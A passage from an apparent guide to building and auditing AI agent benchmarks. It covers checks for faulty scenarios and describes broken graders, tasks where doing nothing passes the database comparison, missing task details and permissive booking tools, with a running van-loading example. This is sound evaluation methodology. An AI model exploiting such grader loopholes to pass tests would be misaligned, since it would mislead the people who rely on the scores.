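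5. Run two or three models of different strength on every version, including the probes and the audit. Read all the failures and a sample of the successes.
6. Correct the faults, fix the scoring rules, and generate new scenarios for the real test.

The checks in steps 2 to 4 follow the method that Zhang and colleagues used to audit existing benchmarks. Of the 146 airline and banking tasks they examined in tau2-bench, the official scoring passed every check on only 89. On 33 tasks, it accepted at least one answer with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. On the other 24, doing nothing was enough to pass the database comparison.

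### Signs that the test is faulty

If every model fails a scenario in every run, the scenario is probably broken. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher then found problems such as a grader that expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. After repairs, and with less restrictive agent software, the score rose to 95%. Zhu and colleagues also recommend checking whether models do worse on easy tasks than on hard ones. Consistent failure on easy tasks suggests that those tasks are impossible as written, and success on only the hard ones suggests that the hard tasks allow a shortcut.

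Missing information is another common cause. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), engineers reviewed 58 verdicts by an automated grader on programming tasks and rated five as wrong. All five were "fail" verdicts on tasks whose descriptions left out details that the grader required. In the van test, a builder should suspect missing information if several models reject the feasible twin for the same reason. That reason may be a real problem that the builder overlooked, such as an item too wide for the door.

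A result that is too good can also indicate a mistake in the test. Rana and Ivanov use a solver to find the best possible outcome for each task, so any agent that appeared to beat it would have revealed a mistake in the specification or the checker. None did in 16,159 runs. In the van test, a plan that loads all 815 kg and passes would be an equivalent warning.

Tools can also introduce faults. In a case from *LiveGeo* (2026), Grok 4.5 had to find a new restaurant for eight people after the original one closed. It chose one whose listing did not show that it could seat eight, but the booking tool confirmed the table. The researchers therefore did not blame the model alone. If the model in the van test registered its load through a tool, the tool would have to reject a load of 815 kg.
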